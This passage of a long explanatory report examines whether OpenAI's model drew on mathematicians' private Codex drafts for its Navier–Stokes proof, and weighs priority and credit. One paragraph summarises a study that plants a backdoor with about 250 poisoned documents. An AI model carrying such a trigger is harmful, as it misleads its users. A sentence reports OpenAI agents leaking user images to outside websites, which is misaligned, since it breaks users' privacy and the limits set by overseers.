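| Pair with Coiculescu, November Euler proof | None | Craik–Criminale waves, each amplified by the shear of the one before | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Craik and Criminale |

### What the parties and experts concluded

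OpenAI's statement that the proofs "differ significantly" and Altman's similar remark are fair descriptions of the papers that both sides released in September. Bubeck's claim that the two groups used totally different means for Euler is overstated. The proofs use different waves and treat the force differently, but both use the growth of one layer to amplify the next.

Scientific American describes the two groups as sharing an approach to Navier–Stokes, "forcing". Both proofs do use a force, but allowing one is more a choice of problem than a method of proof. Quanta Magazine wrote that both groups appeared to have found a way to make an infinite cascade with a smooth force. This describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's work well, but OpenAI's vortex less well.

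Reporters wrote both articles within about a day of the release, before anyone could have studied 166 pages closely. When Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", he was reacting to the news, not comparing the proofs. The magazine warned that working out the differences would take time and that the origins of an AI's mathematical ideas are hard to trace.

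In his first assessment, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, written before OpenAI published, Tao said that the pair had not reached Navier–Stokes, although experts now widely expected a blow-up there, with or without a force. A post that night on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, *Finite-time blowup*, reported Tao's view that the pair's method did not seem far from Navier–Stokes in principle. OpenAI's proof turned out not to be the pair's construction with viscosity added, which would have looked like the next step in their work.

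Alpöge's comparison with the unreleased Euler proof is harder to judge. His description of the waves fits OpenAI's Euler paper, and he knew both arguments. But he is a party to the dispute, and nobody outside his group has publicly compared the two arguments.

### What a resemblance could show

Both groups could have learned the general strategy from published papers, so a similar strategy is weak evidence that OpenAI's model learned from the drafts.

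If OpenAI's proofs shared an unusual choice that the pair had made but not published, that would be much better evidence that the model drew on their work. The most distinctive device in the pair's released proofs is using the force to rotate each layer until its vorticity vanishes. OpenAI's Euler proof has no force, and its Navier–Stokes proof uses the force to start pulses, not to steer them. This is some evidence that the model didn't reproduce those drafts, though it could still have learned something more general from them.

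The unreleased Euler proof matters more because, according to Alpöge and colleagues, it contains the same reduced equations as OpenAI's paper. These equations follow the two main components of a wave's velocity, α₁ and α₂, when the previous wave's shear is very strong:

dα₁/ds = −cos²φ (1 − ε tan φ) α₂ − εs sin(2φ) α₁

dα₂/ds = −α₁

Here s is time in suitable units, φ is the angle through which the wave has turned, and ε is a small number that measures how quickly it turns. These distinctive-looking equations follow from the general wave equations above. Two groups that both decided to drive each Craik–Criminale wave with the shear of the previous one would probably arrive at the same equations. Both would have to work out how that shear acts together with the older flow, and most of the rest is algebra. The decision itself is less obvious, although Fabijonas and Holm had already proposed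 stacking these waves.

The November proof shares more specific features with OpenAI's. Both replace the sine wave with a lopsided one that rises steeply at its centre and falls gently everywhere else. The slope of OpenAI's wave is 1/δ at the centre and never less than −C, where δ is small and C is fixed. Multiplying this wave by δ gives one of the pair's type, whose slope is 1 at the centre and never less than −Ch, where h is small.

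Both groups use this shape to keep the second derivatives of the pressure from becoming too large in the positive direction. They rely on that limit when they choose a starting disturbance by prescribing how it displaces the fluid at a later time. A sine wave would not work, because it falls as steeply as it rises. The groups could have reached this solution independently, since they faced the same obstacle, but it is a much more specific similarity than the use of layers.

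The order of publication limits what this can prove. OpenAI's paper had been public for more than two months when the November paper appeared, so Alpöge and his colleagues could have taken the device from it. They write that Anthropic models produced the group's first unforced proof from the earlier drafts on forced Euler and hypodissipative Navier–Stokes, and that the group later replaced parts of it with its own ideas. In their claim about the work they had finished before OpenAI's release, they don't mention the lopsided wave or the method of choosing the starting disturbance.

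Dated copies of those earlier drafts would therefore help explain the match with OpenAI's paper. If a draft from August already used the lopsided wave to control the pressure, the match would be much harder to explain by shared reading. If the drafts contained only the waves and the reduced equations, the case for coincidence would be stronger. Either way, nobody could tell from the mathematics alone whether an idea had passed between the groups through training data, by word of mouth or not at all.

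The comparison also matters for Navier–Stokes, even though OpenAI's vortex looks little like the pair's published work. OpenAI gave its Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. If an idea from the drafts had helped with Euler, it could also have helped with Navier–Stokes, but be hard to recognise in the finished proof. The pair's hypodissipative drafts are worth comparing with the vortex separately, because their equations are closer to Navier–Stokes than those in the rest of the pair's work at the time.

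## Whether the Codex sessions could have trained the model

OpenAI denies that its agents looked up the pair's drafts, but the drafts could also have helped the model if OpenAI had trained it on them beforehand. The company called this unlikely on September 8, and a day later said the model had not been trained on the last two months of Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

### Looking the drafts up

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, but only within that user's account, and OpenAI's agents were not working in Buckmaster's or Alpöge's account. The agents could have read the drafts only if someone at OpenAI had copied the sessions to a place the agents could reach, or if the agents had broken into the company's storage. Either should have left traces in OpenAI's access logs. Brown's assurances, reported by TNW, are about this route, and no public evidence contradicts them.

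### From a session to a trained model

OpenAI trains on some of its users' work, as Chen acknowledged during the dispute. Opting out of training has an effect under OpenAI's published rules. Some readers took Chen's remark to mean that it makes no difference, but Chen didn't mention the opt-out.

A Codex session would have to pass through five steps before it could influence a model:

1. OpenAI stores the session.
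2. OpenAI checks whether the user's plan and settings allow training on it.
3. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details.
4. OpenAI selects the session, or part of it, for a training set.
5. The model learns from it in some stage of training.

The second step depends on facts that nobody has published. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on content from business accounts or its API unless the customer opts in. An opt-out covers only new conversations, and even after opting out, a user who rates a response allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which the ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change.

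Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge has said which plan he used or whether he had switched training off. Live Science points out that whether the drafts were available for training may depend on the type of account Buckmaster had, an enterprise agreement or a consumer account. He has said that he paid OpenAI a large bill for his group's tools. That fits a business account better than a single personal subscription, but it could also mean several subscriptions or heavy use of one. Alpöge presumably had his own account. If so, switching training off on one man's account would not have protected a draft that the other man also put into Codex.

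OpenAI says the third step removes metadata, names and contact information and should make the data difficult to trace to a user, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that some personal information might remain.

OpenAI does not explain in detail how it selects conversations for training. Its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens. If the pair's drafts came to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, they would make up less than a millionth of such a dataset. They would make up a much larger share of a small, specialised set of advanced mathematics.

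The effect of a session also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A Codex session could in principle be used in any of these ways. If it were used as a reinforcement learning task, the draft itself might be in the model's input during training, even if it never was again.

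User content reaches OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI's agents sent data from these systems to outside websites, including 53 images from ChatGPT users who had not opted out. Nothing connects that leak to Codex drafts or Navier–Stokes.

### Why an idea survives the removal of names

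Suppose a draft explains that the force should rotate each layer until its vorticity vanishes, as in the pair's Boussinesq proof. A model could learn this method from the draft even if OpenAI first deleted Buckmaster's name, email address and university.

Removing those details also makes the draft harder to find, because OpenAI can no longer use an account number to list everything in a training set that came from Buckmaster. It could still search for the mathematics, because very few texts from before September 2026 would have combined layers of warm and cold fluid, a smooth force and a rotation that cancels the vorticity. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* makes the general point that a new mathematical idea can identify its originator to anyone in the field.

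To run such a search, OpenAI would need the original drafts to compare with its data, either from the pair or from its own stored copy of the sessions. The search could miss a draft that a model had summarised or reworded before training. So removing names makes the pair's work harder to trace, but not impossible.

### What the dates allow

Buckmaster and Alpöge used Codex for about a year, so their later drafts had much less time to be used in training the model than their earlier ones.

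| Period | The pair's work | Route into the model | OpenAI's answer of September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 to early July 2026 | Preliminary results | Any stage of training | Doesn't cover it |
| Early July to August 14 | Further preliminary results | More likely a later stage than pretraining | Rules out Buckmaster's Codex prompts |
| August 15 to 27 | Euler and Boussinesq proofs, and the Lean check | Possible if OpenAI turned sessions into training data within about two weeks | Rules out Buckmaster's Codex prompts |
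| August 28 to September 5 | Write-ups and audits of the proofs | Possible only if OpenAI added new user data while training the model | Rules out Buckmaster's Codex prompts |

Pretraining a model of this size normally takes weeks or months, yet OpenAI says that the internal model's performance had already improved sharply by September 1, four days after training began on August 28. That training was therefore probably a later stage, in which OpenAI continued to train an existing model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is right, the company had collected most of the model's pretraining text well before the pair's breakthrough, and the August drafts could have entered the training data only during the later stage.

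The sessions are slightly more likely to have influenced the further trained version used later in the run. That version could have learned from sessions recorded after August 28, but only if OpenAI was adding user data to its training within days. It could equally have improved by training longer on the same data or on more problems. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the switch or say whether the new version had seen any new data.

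The earliest drafts had the most time to reach the training data but were probably the least useful to the model. Before the breakthrough, the pair were mostly extending published work, and the model could have learned much of the same mathematics from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The August drafts contained the new proofs but had less than two weeks to reach the training data before August 28. The hypodissipative drafts could be an exception because they bear on unforced blow-up, but Alpöge and his colleagues haven't said when they wrote them.

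It is hard to explain why OpenAI's September 9 answer, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, covered only two months of Buckmaster's sessions. If OpenAI had stopped collecting user data for the model before July, that would have ruled out Alpöge's sessions too. If Buckmaster's account was ineligible for training, the company wouldn't have needed to limit its answer to two months, unless he had changed his plan or a setting in July. OpenAI may just have been answering a reporter's question about those two months.

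### How much a model keeps from a few documents

OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models do not store copies of their training data. Training instead slightly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Those adjustments can still preserve a passage word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. Passages repeated within a document were more likely to be recovered, and a year of successive drafts would repeat many of the same definitions and arguments.

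*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

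So a tiny share of the training data can have a specific effect on a model. But the researchers designed those documents to teach one simple association, which is far easier to learn than a new way to construct a fluid singularity. The experiment doesn't show how many drafts a model would need to learn a proof technique, or whether it would use the technique on a different equation.

Outsiders would struggle to tell from the model's behaviour whether it had trained on the drafts. The usual method, membership inference, relies on a model tending to predict a text more confidently if it has trained on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues tested a demanding version of the method on models with up to a billion parameters. They trained many comparison models on known selections of web text, so they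 could check every guess. In practical settings, given one document from the training set and one from outside it, the method would identify the training document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An outsider would find it harder to test OpenAI's model this way. The model was unreleased when it found the proof, and nobody outside the company could train comparison models of that size. The pair's papers and Lean files are now public, so any later model may have learned the arguments from them. A test would have to use a version of the model from before September 8 and passages that the pair never published.

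### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, asked OpenAI about training a month before Buckmaster did, and got a firmer answer. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, including whether a non-sofic group exists. Thom had been discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT.

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations, or reorderings, of finitely many objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like. More exactly, for every finite set F of its elements and every ε > 0, there must be a number n and a way to assign to each element g in F a permutation φ(g) of n objects, so that:

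- φ(gh) and φ(g)φ(h) differ on at most εn objects, whenever g, h and gh are all in F;
- φ(g) and φ(h) differ on at least (1 − ε)n objects, whenever g and h are different elements of F.

The whole numbers under addition are sofic, for example. You can arrange n objects in a circle and match each number with a shift by that many places, so 3 matches a shift of three places. One shift followed by another is then the same as a shift by the sum of the two numbers, and if n is large enough, the shifts for any two different numbers from F take each object to two different places.

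For about 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic. To prove that a group is a counterexample, a mathematician has to rule out every approximation of it. Thom and Gábor Kun had published an approach based on expanders, which are networks with few connections per point that are very hard to split into parts. They aimed to build a group for which any approximation would produce expanders with a kind of matching, or pairing of points, that expanders cannot have. According to The CyberSec Guru, the decisive step of Astra's proof builds on Thom and Kun's methods.

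Thom was surprised that Astra had taken this route, because he thought approaches based on quantum games were more promising. For months, he and a colleague had used ChatGPT to work on the matching problem and on extensions of his work with Kun. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he had switched off training on June 29, but that setting doesn't cover earlier conversations.

Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". According to Thom, Sellke's whole answer on the point was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

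Thom returned to this reply in September, after OpenAI's more cautious statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He now thought Sellke could have been answering only the question about access. In Mastodon posts quoted by The CyberSec Guru, he called the reply "at minimum, unjustifiably broad and materially misleading" and, looking back, "plainly dishonest". He asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial but didn't claim to have proof that it had used his conversations. OpenAI had not publicly addressed the posts by September 10, according to Notebookcheck.

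Thom is right that the reply went further than OpenAI's later statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He had put both questions in one sentence, so "that did not happen" naturally reads as an answer to both. But the difference doesn't show that Sellke was dishonest. OpenAI may have had a good reason to exclude Thom's conversations, such as an early cut-off for Astra's training data. Or Sellke may have answered too quickly, thinking only of direct access. Without an explanation, Thom can't tell which happened.

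In both cases, a mathematician had used OpenAI's tools on an approach that few others were pursuing, and an OpenAI model then solved a famous problem in the same area. However, some such matches would happen even if OpenAI never trained on anyone's conversations, because many mathematicians use ChatGPT and OpenAI's models have solved more than a hundred open problems. For a good number of those problems, some specialist had probably discussed related ideas with ChatGPT beforehand. Kun and Thom's approach and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's were also both in print, and a model that searches widely may try a route that most experts consider less promising.

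### Tests that could settle it

OpenAI should check the collaborators' accounts first, because this takes little work and could rule out that the drafts reached the model through training. It would list every account they used, with the plan, the training settings and the date of any change. It would also look for rated conversations and check the separate Codex setting. Buckmaster and Alpöge could do part of this themselves by publishing their plans and settings. If all the sessions were ineligible for training throughout the year, and OpenAI followed its own rules, the drafts could not have reached the model that way. If some sessions were eligible, the check would show only that OpenAI could have trained on them.

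The next step would be to search the training data for the pair's equations, unusual notation and longer passages. The search should cover every model that took part, including the internal model, Astra, which wrote the Lean version, and Codex, which OpenAI used to combine its agents' findings. A match would prove that a draft was in the data, but not that it affected the result. Finding nothing would be strong evidence against training on the drafts, but weaker evidence if OpenAI also trains on summaries or rewritten versions of conversations.

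Lawyers for the *New York Times* and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data for their copyright lawsuit, according to *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). The article also reports that OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased evidence the lawyers had gathered, so an independent examiner would need to keep a separate copy of the results. The examiner could look for the pair's drafts without publishing them or the rest of the training data.

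The agents' logs come third. They would be the best evidence on whether the agents looked anything up, but much weaker evidence about training. If an agent suddenly proposed an idea that also appears in an unpublished draft, it could have learned the idea in training or worked it out itself. A sudden appearance would be more suspicious than a long series of failed attempts that led to the same idea, but it wouldn't prove that the idea came from training.

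OpenAI has resisted handing over another kind of log, the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a court ordered it to give the *New York Times* and its co-plaintiffs in November 2025. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company objected that this would set "a dangerous precedent" because the order covered conversations regardless of their relevance. That objection would be weaker here because the agents' messages come from one research project and AI models wrote most of them. OpenAI could release them without exposing millions of users' private conversations, though it might still want to protect details of an unreleased model.

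Retraining the model without the drafts would be the most direct test of whether they made a difference. It would also be by far the most expensive, and OpenAI would have no reason to do it unless the search of the training data had found them. OpenAI would have to train one version with the drafts and one without, keep everything else the same, and run both on the problem several times. A single failure by the version without the drafts would be weak evidence that they mattered, because thousands of agents working on a proof can succeed or fail by chance.

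A smaller experiment could answer most of the question. OpenAI could ask the September version of the model, and a version from before any of the drafts could have entered its training, how to make the force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's construction smooth. Both would have access to the same papers, none published after September 5. Mathematicians who didn't know which version had produced which answer could count how often each version proposed a device found only in the drafts. The later version might do better because it was more capable, so they would also need to compare the two on problems that Buckmaster and Alpöge had never worked on.

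## Who deserves credit, and whether the race was fair

Both groups published within a day of each other, with public time stamps, so it is fairly easy to tell who proved what first, whatever OpenAI's model learned from. It is harder to say how much credit belongs to the people whose ideas the groups used, and whether OpenAI should have joined the race when it did.

### How mathematicians assign priority

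Priority normally goes to whoever first makes a complete proof public. Mathematicians now usually do this by posting a preprint, a paper that no journal has refereed yet, on an open server that records the date. Referees may take years to check the proof, but if it is correct, priority dates from the preprint. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, as preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal.

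Groups that reach the same result independently at about the same time usually share the credit. Authors also have to say whose ideas they used, because proving a result first doesn't give them credit for methods that others developed. Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose programme he had completed, deserved as much credit as he did.

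A private proof earns no priority, since nobody else can check it or build on it. Checking the proof in Lean strengthens a priority claim only a little. Buckmaster and Alpöge say that Lean accepted their Euler proof on August 22. If so, they had a correct proof that day, and could be surer of it than most mathematicians can be of an unpublished draft. But outsiders have only their word for the date. A digital fingerprint of the file, posted publicly that day, would have shown that the file existed by then without revealing the proof.

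Even a reliably dated Lean file can't show where its ideas came from. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at UC Berkeley and TU Berlin, wrote on September 9 that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the discovery process was fair. Torres (2026) reported her comments in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science.

### Who proved what first

| Result | First public proof | Earlier private date, by the group's own account |
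|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 8, 3:58 a.m. UTC | August 15 (Lean check August 22) |
| Euler blow-up with no force | OpenAI, September 8, 5:20 p.m. UTC | During the run that began around September 1 |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force | OpenAI, September 8, 5:20 p.m. UTC | September 5 (Lean check September 6) |
| Hypodissipative Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force | Still unpublished in November | Before September 8 (Lean check unfinished) |

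Nobody disputes the first row. OpenAI wrote that it recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler and congratulated them on a "remarkable mathematical achievement". Quanta Magazine reported that the company ceded priority for "the 3D Euler result", but OpenAI did so only for the forced version.

The order of publication mattered a great deal because OpenAI's Euler theorem is stronger than Alpöge and Buckmaster's result. They showed that a fluid without friction can blow up under a smooth force, which OpenAI's theorem implies because a force of zero counts as smooth. If OpenAI had published first, Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof would still have been new and worth reading, but they could hardly have claimed to be the first to show that such a blow-up exists.

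OpenAI has priority on unforced Euler. By the usual convention, this holds even if the pair's unpublished work already contained much of the argument for removing the force, as they say it did. Their unforced proof came more than two months after OpenAI's, so it can count as a simultaneous discovery only if they can show that they had essentially finished it by September.

Buckmaster and Alpöge are further from earning credit for the hypodissipative result. On September 7, Buckmaster announced only that they believed they had it. Colleagues can learn from such an announcement that somebody is close, but anyone who posted a full proof first would have priority. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng keep the credit for the 2024 version with a rough force.

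Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge says he had a proof for forced Navier–Stokes. The argument is about what OpenAI owes to others, which is hard to work out because its paper names "OpenAI" as the only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides where the strategy came from and what the company's researchers and agents each contributed. The objection is fair, although OpenAI's post describes some of the division of labour. The corporate byline also leaves no named mathematician responsible for the paper's account of earlier work.

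### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Buckmaster and Fefferman both gave the central credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," but said he was very happy for Buckmaster.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers clearly owe a debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and acknowledge it. The debt is less direct in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which uses a vortex instead of layers. The European Mathematical Society still wrote that OpenAI's solution "does not come out of a vacuum", but the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

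That omission is hard to defend, even though the vortex is a different mechanism. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a forced blow-up was worth pursuing while most specialists left the force out, and choosing the right problem is a contribution. OpenAI also gave its Euler solution, which does build on layers, to the agents that later solved Navier–Stokes. A human author who had reached the proof the same way would have been expected to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

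### The Clay prize

OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute accepts no direct submissions. It considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Neither of September's announcements could therefore win the prize before autumn 2028.

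In the rules, the institute also promises to consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution" (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). If it does, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. TheHigherGeometer, a mathematician who posts on Mastodon under that name, imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since an AI can't receive it. The quoted passage provides for adding people to an award but doesn't mention replacing the solver.

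It isn't obvious that OpenAI's proof meets the "depends crucially" test either. The vortex argument doesn't mathematically require the layered construction, but the agents had a layered Euler solution in front of them when they found the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute would have to decide whether mathematical or historical dependence matters, and it may never say how it decided. Under an archived copy of the rules, it doesn't have to explain its decisions to solvers, and records of its deliberations stay private for fifty years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

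The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful so far. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated September 11, described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On November 20, Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which prompted the institute to publish its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on December 4. The update acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but says their principles still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A Lean file can establish correctness, but mathematicians still have to understand the proof, whether it comes from OpenAI or from Alpöge.

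### Whether the forced version is the real problem

Some specialists think OpenAI answered the question as written but not the one they care about. In Howlett's September 21 article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". On this view, a blow-up should come from the fluid's own motion, and a force designed to cause one is a loophole. Córdoba disagrees. He told Howlett that all the fluids we know of are under some external force, so including one "makes complete sense".

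Howlett reports that three mathematicians had just shown that OpenAI's method can never work without a force. The theorem is narrower than that. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, study solutions that share two features with OpenAI's. If τ is the time left before the supposed singularity, the features are:

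- Averaged around the axis, the velocity towards or away from the axis is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2), and the vertical and rotational velocities are at most a constant times τ^(−1/2 − h). Similar limits apply to their first and second derivatives.
- In a core around the singular point, which may shrink to nothing, the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis.

They prove that such a solution can't blow up at that point if the force is real-analytic in space and its derivatives up to second order stay bounded. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in one small region determine it everywhere. Smoothness is a weaker condition. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside some region and non-zero inside it.

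The first half of the proof uses the fact that an analytic force makes the velocity analytic in space at every moment before the singular time. If a copy of the whole flow is rotated about the axis and subtracted from the original, the difference is zero in the core, because the core is symmetric. An analytic function that is zero in a small region is zero everywhere, so the entire flow nearby must be symmetric. This rules out the pulses that OpenAI uses to repair the mismatch around its vortex. The second half shows that a symmetric flow within those limits stays smooth.

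A force of zero is analytic, so nobody can simply delete the force from OpenAI's construction and keep the singularity. Uniform gravity is analytic too, which weakens Córdoba's point as a defence of this force. But the theorem does not apply to a construction that lacks either feature. Vicol has worked closely with Buckmaster, though that does not affect whether the theorem is true.

The argument about the loophole became much weaker on November 20, when a post on Tao's blog announced an unforced Navier–Stokes singularity. By the theorem of Constantin and colleagues, that singularity can't have both features of OpenAI's vortex. It answers the question Silvestre called the most important and also proves option C of the official problem. The Clay Institute could now have two solutions to consider, the second of which doesn't rely on the loophole. OpenAI would still have been first to settle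 the problem as Fefferman wrote it.

### Racing after a rumour

Mathematicians have few written rules about competition, but they have customs. In a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) described one that gives a professor a reason not to step in and solve a problem after hearing that a colleague's PhD student is working on it. The post contrasted this with a multibillion-dollar company that hears somebody may have solved a problem and "decides to throw all their efforts at it".

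The comparison only partly fits. The custom protects students, who may have worked for years on a single thesis problem, whereas Buckmaster is an established professor and Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors. Nobody can reserve a Millennium problem, either. But Alpöge and Buckmaster had a verified proof for Euler and wanted a few more weeks to make it readable, and OpenAI reached a stronger theorem in less than a week. Until recently, a rival who heard a rumour and started from nothing would have had almost no chance of overtaking them within a few weeks, so a leak did little harm.

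Tao has warned that races like this discourage mathematicians from sharing their research directions. Mathematicians normally describe unfinished work in seminars and conversations because they get useful suggestions and listeners can't easily finish the work before they do. If a hint can let someone else prove the result within days, it is safer to say nothing until the paper is out. Students would probably suffer most, since they rely on hearing what others are trying and have the least to fall back on if someone else proves their result first.

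OpenAI says in its defence that it was testing a new model, set the model to work on every open Millennium problem, and offered to let the pair go first. The offer deserves some weight, because many competitors would have published without making one. The company's main theorem was also about different equations from the pair's, so OpenAI had no duty to withhold it indefinitely.

But testing a model doesn't require publishing its results immediately. OpenAI gives a separate reason for publishing when it did, which is to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. That is a good reason to publish, but it would have been just as good a few weeks later. By September 6 OpenAI knew that two people were close to releasing related work and wanted time to write it up properly. The company had little to lose by waiting unless it feared that somebody else, perhaps Anthropic, would announce a Navier–Stokes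 proof first.

The race was also unequal because almost nobody could use a model like OpenAI's. The European Mathematical Society joined in "admiration and celebration" of the result, but said it was "a major problem" for open science that the model is internal. The same complaint would apply to Alpöge and Buckmaster if, as Bubeck says, they used Anthropic's internal models.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

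On September 11, twenty-five Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories include Tao himself and range from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. The declaration grew out of a week of discussion among them. Tao regretted that they had not consulted more widely, as the organisers of the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had, but said the matter was too urgent for that.

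The medallists argue that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They write that for mathematicians, solving a famous problem is a proxy for understanding. A new proof usually brings new ideas, which others simplify and teach until they reach textbooks. A company that uses problems as a benchmark can collect the solutions without any of that happening. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

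The declaration says that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite relevant work by others, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". It doesn't name OpenAI, Buckmaster or Navier–Stokes, and it proposes no specific rule. Its complaint about rushed announcements also fits the pair's Euler paper. Buckmaster himself called that paper slop, although he blamed OpenAI for the hurry and was careful about whom he credited.

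The medallists' declaration is better considered separately from Buckmaster's statement and Thom's complaint about the non-sofic group. The medallists object to what companies do openly, whereas Buckmaster and Thom asked whether a company had trained on their private work. Neither has shown that it did, and the declaration's argument doesn't depend on the answer. Torres instead treats the declaration and Buckmaster's statement as "the same argument at different levels of abstraction", and suggests that Thom's complaint makes it a pattern.

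More than 7,000 people had signed by September 18, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that standards of proof have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He says it isn't necessarily a flaw if an AI's proof takes "a village of mathematicians" to interpret. His argument answers the worry about understanding better than the worry about credit, because the mathematicians interpreting a proof still need to know whose ideas are in it.

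Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, accepts the criticism of the companies but thinks some of it applies to mathematicians too. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he disputes the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care", and finds it ironic that a letter objecting to hurry was itself hurried. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign, gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Tao also published the post on his own blog.

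OpenAI changed how it releases results that autumn, using an advisory group of mathematicians and outside "shepherds". A specialist who knows the literature is well placed to notice a missing citation like the one in the Navier–Stokes paper, and to turn a model's proof into something people can learn from. But the shepherds start work after the model has found the proof, so they can do little for a mathematician who was already close to the same result.

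## Keeping unpublished research confidential in AI coding tools

A mathematician who writes up a proof in Codex gives an unpublished draft to OpenAI, which also trains models, may be trying to prove the same theorem, and can put 10,000 agents on the problem. Mathematicians have always had to trust somebody with unfinished work, but a journal referee can rarely prove a stronger theorem within a week of reading a manuscript, and a company that only stores files has no reason to try.

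The customer can't check what became of the drafts. Koutian Wu points out in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that Buckmaster could only ask OpenAI, and that its reply was his only evidence. OpenAI doesn't always fully answer general questions either. Willison once asked an OpenAI employee how the company stops a model from repeating one customer's secret access key to another. The employee said OpenAI is very careful about this but wouldn't describe its methods.

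### Terms by tool and plan

How a provider may use a draft often depends more on the user's plan than on the company. Providers usually don't train models on business customers' work unless the customer agrees to share it, while people with individual subscriptions usually have to opt out in their settings.

OpenAI's personal plans follow this pattern, and the opt-out doesn't apply to earlier conversations. The version of OpenAI's policy dated March 13, 2026, which its Navier–Stokes post links to, lists ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of personal services but not Codex, so a careful reader in the spring could have missed that Codex was covered. The policy also omits the exception for rated conversations. OpenAI's help pages cover both points.

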